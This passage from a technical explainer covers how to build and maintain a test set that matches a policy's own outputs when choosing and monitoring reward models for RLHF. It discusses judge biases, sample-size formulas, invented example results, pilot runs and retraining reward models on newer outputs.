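Model B follows the advice of Malik and colleagues to reuse a top model's recipe and not the checkpoint itself.

### Prompts from the training run

The team sets aside 3,000 of the problems it was going to train on. It picks them at random, so that subjects and difficulty levels appear in the same proportions as in training. The test prompts keep any system prompts or earlier conversation turns that came with the training prompts.

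Neither the policy nor the reward models should train on these prompts. The team can ensure this for model B, but for model A it has to search the published training data for overlaps. If it misses some, A will look more accurate than it is on new problems.

### Responses from more than one stage

The policy generates 32 responses to each prompt, using the temperature and length limit planned for training. These 96,000 responses match the policy's outputs only at the start of the training run.

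To find errors that are rare at the start, the team samples 256 responses to each of 300 prompts and, for each prompt, keeps the four that each candidate reward model scores highest. A flaw that affects 1% of the policy's outputs has a 28% chance of appearing among 32 responses and a 92% chance of appearing among 256. If a candidate overrates responses with the flaw, its top four will probably include one.

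This kind of selection can stand in for training only if the policy will stay fairly close to its starting point. Frick and colleagues argue that choosing from 32 samples shifts a policy's outputs about as far as PPO would, and that shift is 2.5 nats by the standard formula. But Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained small policies with PPO and a very weak KL penalty, and some moved more than 200 nats. No feasible number of samples would produce a shift that large. For a long run with a weak penalty, the team also needs responses from later checkpoints of a short pilot run or an earlier run with a similar policy.

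These additions make the test set depend on the candidates. The responses that model A scores highest are the most likely to contain the flaws A overrates. If the set included A's top responses but not B's, A would look worse than B even if B's errors were equally serious. Adding responses from a pilot run trained with A has the same effect. The team should take equal numbers of responses from each candidate, test every candidate on all of them, and report the results separately for each source.

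A fourth candidate would need its own top responses in the pool, and the team would then have to score the first three again. The original 96,000 responses don't have this problem, because no reward model influenced them.

### Labelling the responses

For problems with a known answer, a program can label every response, but it will make some mistakes because the same answer can be written in many forms. Malik and colleagues therefore checked every mathematics item in RewardBench 2 by hand. For factual questions, they asked two language models to judge each response independently and kept only the labels on which both agreed. This removes many wrong labels, but it probably also removes the hardest responses, which a matched test set needs.

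The requests for explanations have no answer key, so people or a stronger judge must compare the responses. Judges are cheaper than people but less reliable than they may seem. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reverses 8% of its verdicts when asked again at a temperature of 1. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges and found that a response's style influenced them much more than its position in the pair. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong judges and reward models were still susceptible to several biases.

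Telling a judge to ignore superficial features can make it miss real differences in quality. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) instructed three recent models to disregard citations. The share of cases in which a worse answer won because it had citations fell from as much as 50.5% to zero, but some versions of the instruction also made the judges declare ties between answers that differed in quality. A policy's own responses are often close in quality, so a matched test set would lose many useful pairs to such ties. Correcting for length also made a judge worse at finding the best summary in one set from *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, where longer summaries tended to be better.

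The team can measure the judge's errors by having people label a random sample of the same pairs. Let $e$ be the share of pairs that the judge labels wrongly, and $a$ a reward model's true accuracy. If the two make their errors independently, the measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{m-e}{1-2e}.$$

If 10% of labels are wrong, true accuracies of 65% and 68% are measured as 62.0% and 64.4%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.4 and takes about 1.6 times as many pairs to detect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a similar correction for judges that mark single responses right or wrong, with separate error rates for right and wrong responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also lets the error rates differ between groups of responses. That would help here because a judge may make more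 mistakes on the candidates' top-scored responses than on ordinary ones.

Neither the formula nor extra pairs will help if the judge shares a candidate's errors. When both prefer the same wrong response, the test counts the candidate as correct. The judge should therefore be unrelated to any candidate, and the human-labelled sample should include enough pairs on which the judge and each candidate agree.

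### When the policy is as strong as its judges

Labelling gets harder as the policy improves. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, reports this trend across 14 batches of human comparisons. As the models got better, annotators more often rated one response only negligibly better than the other, or said they were unsure.

Meta's helpfulness reward model was 80.7% accurate on pairs that annotators rated "significantly better", 67.5% on "better", 60.9% on "slightly better" and 54.7% on "negligibly better" or unsure. If each rating made up a quarter of the test set, the model's overall accuracy would be 66%. With shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the same model's accuracy would be 62%. A team that tracks accuracy over time should therefore record how strong each preference is and report accuracy for each level.

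Meta's researchers say that accuracy on pairs where one response is clearly better matters most for improving the policy. This makes sense for rejection sampling, the method they used at first, which fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring of several responses. If two of those responses are almost equally good, picking the slightly worse one does little harm.

A judge that is no stronger than the policy can still label well if it has information the policy lacked, such as a reference solution or the results of running the code. Experts can also spend longer on a response than in ordinary annotation and use tools to check it. If none of this is possible, the test set measures only agreement with a judge that may be wrong.

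Some developers already use judges no stronger than the policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that for DeepSeek-V4, the policy also serves as the reward model and grades responses against written criteria. Such a reward model needs repeated testing because it changes whenever the policy does.

### Which prompts to keep, and how many pairs

Once the program has labelled the 96,000 responses, the team drops the problems whose responses are all right or all wrong, since these provide no pair to rank. It also follows Frick and colleagues in dropping problems on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of responses are correct. This step can remove many problems, since responses to the same problem are often all right or all wrong. Suppose 1,200 of the team's 3,000 problems remain.

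The number of pairs the team needs depends on the smallest difference it wants to detect. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of telling an accuracy of 65% from one of 68%, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. If each reward model scores its own independent pairs, the standard formula gives, for each model,

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.65\times0.35+0.68\times0.32\big]}{(0.68-0.65)^2} \approx 3{,}900.$$

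The team needs fewer if all the candidates score the same pairs, because pairs that two candidates both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between them. Let $\psi$ be the share of pairs on which exactly one of the two is right. The requirement is then roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\psi}{0.03^2}.$$

About 2,200 pairs are enough if $\psi$ is 25%, and about 1,300 if it is 15%. If the candidates' errors are unrelated, $\psi$ is about 45% and the number of pairs needed goes back up to 3,900.

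Comparing three candidates takes three comparisons, and keeping the overall risk of a false difference at 5% raises the number of pairs needed from 2,200 to about 2,900. Pairs from the same problem also tend to resemble each other. With five pairs per problem and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the team needs $1 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ times as many, or about 5,200 pairs from 1,050 problems, so the 1,200 problems that passed the filter are enough.

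Human comparisons take much longer than a program's labels. If three people spend five minutes each on a pair, 400 pairs of explanations take 100 person-hours. With $\psi$ at 25%, the team can reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more with 400 pairs. They can use these pairs to reject a candidate that judges explanations badly, but not to choose between two good ones.

### Reading the results

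The team measures each candidate's accuracy on pairs from the starting policy and on pairs from the top-scored responses. It also computes best-of-K curves and, after putting all scores on a common scale, reward variance. It can add harm-aware accuracy at little cost. Here are some invented results, for a policy that gets 45% of the remaining problems right with a single response:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
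|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 score | 78 | 73 | 75 |
| Accuracy on the starting policy's responses | 68% | 65% | 66% |
| Accuracy on top-scored responses | 54% | 62% | 61% |
| Correct with best-of-8 | 57% | 57% | 56% |
| Correct with best-of-32 | 51% | 61% | 60% |
| Reward variance | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Model A has the highest accuracy on ordinary responses, but it does much worse on top-scored ones, and the answers it selects get worse as K rises from 8 to 32. Both results suggest that it overrates some rare wrong answers, which training would make more common. It might still be a good choice for best-of-4, where such answers would rarely appear.

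Models B and C are too close in accuracy to separate. C's low reward variance suggests that it may train the policy slowly with PPO or RLOO, though GRPO's rescaling might avoid this.

The team shouldn't combine these measures into one number, since no study has established how to weight them. The table is more useful for deciding which candidates to reject and what to check in a training run.

### A short training run as a check

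The team next trains the policy for 100 steps with B and, separately, with C, and grades both policies' answers against answer keys on problems outside the training data. Small differences between their scores will mean little. When Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated one checkpoint twice on 500 problems, sampling four responses per problem, it scored 74.85% and 73.90%. Their comparison of two trained policies on the same test had a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. That margin doesn't include variation between training runs, so a 2-point lead for B after one run would be weak evidence.

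A short run can also end before the problem appears. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, one policy learned from a specially trained reasoning judge, and another learned from a judge using the same model without that training. The first policy had the higher peak Elo rating, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, against 542 for the second. The final gap is small compared with the usual fluctuations in these ratings, so it isn't clear that the order reversed. But a pilot that stopped at the peak would have shown a lead that later disappeared.

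The 100-step run is therefore most useful for catching early failures, such as a policy that doesn't improve at all. If the full run is much longer, the team should keep testing during it.

### Cost and comparability

Building the test set in this example takes about 173,000 responses, including the 256 responses to each of 300 problems. A 100-step run like Agnihotri and Kapoor's generates 25,600, so pilot runs with all three candidates would need fewer than half as many responses as the test set, though they would also require updating the policy's weights. With only three candidates and a small policy, a team could reasonably skip the test set and run the pilots.

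The test set takes fewer resources than the alternative when there are many candidate reward models, because each new one only has to score stored responses. The team can also use the set to see why a candidate fails, and reuse it to monitor the full training run.

A matched test set can't replace a public benchmark for comparing reward models across laboratories. An accuracy of 65% on one laboratory's policy may reflect a better reward model than 70% on another's, if the first policy's responses are harder to tell apart. Laboratories may also be unwilling to publish their training prompts or outputs from unreleased models. They could make their results somewhat easier to compare by testing the same few public reward models on their own sets and reporting how far their own model outperforms them, though the size of that lead also depends on the policy.

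### Signs that the test set is out of date

The set stops matching the policy as training changes the policy's outputs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends monitoring the distribution of scores, disagreement between different checks, and responses with unusually high rewards that do poorly on independent tests. It also recommends keeping a version history of everything that affects the reward, including a judge's instructions and grading criteria. Without that history, a change in accuracy caused by an edited instruction could be mistaken for one caused by the policy.

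A second reward model trained on different data is an inexpensive independent check. *Llama 2* describes using one trained on public preference data to see whether its scores stopped rising while those of Meta's main reward models kept rising. Meta had not seen this happen, and its researchers suggest that regular updates to the models may have prevented it. Two reward models can share a flaw, though, so agreement between them is only weak reassurance.

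New labels are a better test. In their simulated experiments, Wolf and colleagues compared the reward model with the reference every 300 steps, using 2,000 prompts outside the training data. They compared whole score distributions as well as averages, because a mismatch among the highest scores can affect training without changing the average much.

A check during training can be smaller than the original test, since it only has to detect a large drop. If model B was 65% accurate on the starting policy's responses, about 280 new independent pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 57%. If accuracy falls, the team should find out whether the reward model has got worse at judging this policy's responses or the pairs have become harder. It can have a second group of people label the same pairs. If the two groups agree less often than before, harder pairs are at least part of the explanation.

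The test set should include pairs that compare a new response with one from an earlier checkpoint. If nearly every output has since acquired the same flaw, only a comparison with an older response will reveal it. Meta had both its newest and previous models write responses for the next round of annotation, which also let it compare the two models without extra annotation.

At each refresh, the team should apply the 10% to 90% filter again, because problems the policy never solved at the start may now be useful and others may have become too easy. Keeping some of the original pairs lets the team see whether a retrained reward model has become less accurate on the older responses.

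### Retraining the reward model on new outputs

A better test set won't fix a reward model that has become inaccurate. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on outputs unlike those it learned from, so Meta collected new human preferences on its latest models' outputs before each round of training. The weekly batches of comparisons grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the fourteenth and totaled 1.4 million. Over this period, Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model with human feedback.

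Meta held out 1,000 examples from each batch to test its reward models, an early large-scale case of a test set that grew as the policy changed. The test set matched the policy only approximately, because the two responses in a pair came from different versions of the model, sampled at varying temperatures. Meta also kept public preference data in the training mixture and saw no harm from it.

Lambert notes that the need for preference data from the policy itself is not well documented, and that the evidence comes largely from reports like Meta's, which don't compare the alternatives. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) supports using such data in theory, because data closer to the policy's outputs reduces one source of error in the paper's bounds, but it gives no rule for how many labels to collect.

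In a small controlled test, Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the reference. Before each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, the reference model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model.

A reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 pairs did much better in the fourth round than the original had in the first. Both were trained on the same amount of data, so the improvement came from using newer responses. Training on the pairs from all the rounds worked best, though it also used more data. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

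Restarting each round from the original policy and training it with the new reward model was the most reliable approach. Policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. A team that detects a problem late in a run may therefore have to discard the policy, even after repairing the reward model.

New labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer or none. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* needs human labels for only part of the data. At each training step, the method uses the examples with human feedback to update a model that scores judges' written critiques, then applies that model to the remaining examples.

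Wang, Wu and colleagues' method, SAVE, trains the reward model further without new labels. The reward model learns to predict its own average score for each prompt. The policy's responses that score clearly above this prediction are then used as good examples, and those clearly below it as bad ones. The reward model's average accuracy on six fixed benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, compared with 76.4% after more training on stored data. A new policy trained with the improved reward model had a win rate of 33.9% on a chat evaluation, compared with 30.2% for one trained with the original.

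These gains are small, and the benchmarks can't show whether the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs. SAVE may also fail to correct errors that the reward model makes confidently. In the triangle example with four responses, the wrong isosceles answer scored 1.4, above the average of 1.0, so SAVE could treat it as a good example and raise its score further. A simpler version, which pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, brought almost no improvement. Wang, Wu and colleagues explain that it widens the gap between the two scores even when both responses are equally good.

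Real outcomes can provide labels that don't depend on the reward model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, use them to retrain a reward model along with a policy that acts over many steps, for example by operating a computer. The reward model judges each step three times, giving +1 for a good step and −1 for a bad one. If $O$ is +1 when the whole task succeeds and −1 when it fails, and $\bar S$ is the average of the three judgments, the policy's reward for the step is

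$$R = O + \bar S.$$

The reward model then receives a reward of $R \times S$ for each judgment $S$. If the task succeeds and two of the three judgments are positive, $R$ is 4/3, so the reward is 4/3 for each positive judgment and −4/3 for the negative one. Because $\bar S$ stays between −1 and 1, the outcome always determines which judgments the training encourages. This ties the reward model's training to real results, but it also penalizes correct judgments of good steps in tasks that failed for another reason.

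On computer tasks, the reward model's accuracy in judging steps rose from 86.0% to 88.7%, measured against a majority vote by a stronger model. The policy completed 49.6% of 230 test tasks, compared with 48.3% when the reward model stayed fixed, a difference well within the noise. In a text-based household game, the improvement was larger, from 51.1% to 55.6%.

Results improved further when the system also rewrote tasks that the policy completed more than 80% or less than 20% of the time. On computer tasks, the reward model's accuracy reached 91.3% and the policy's success rate reached 52.1%. Wang, Xie and colleagues explain that a reward model needs to train on both successes and failures. If the policy nearly always fails, the reward model learns mostly to label steps as bad and learns little about recognizing good ones. Rewriting the tasks also changes the training prompts, so a matched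 test set would need new prompts as well as new responses.
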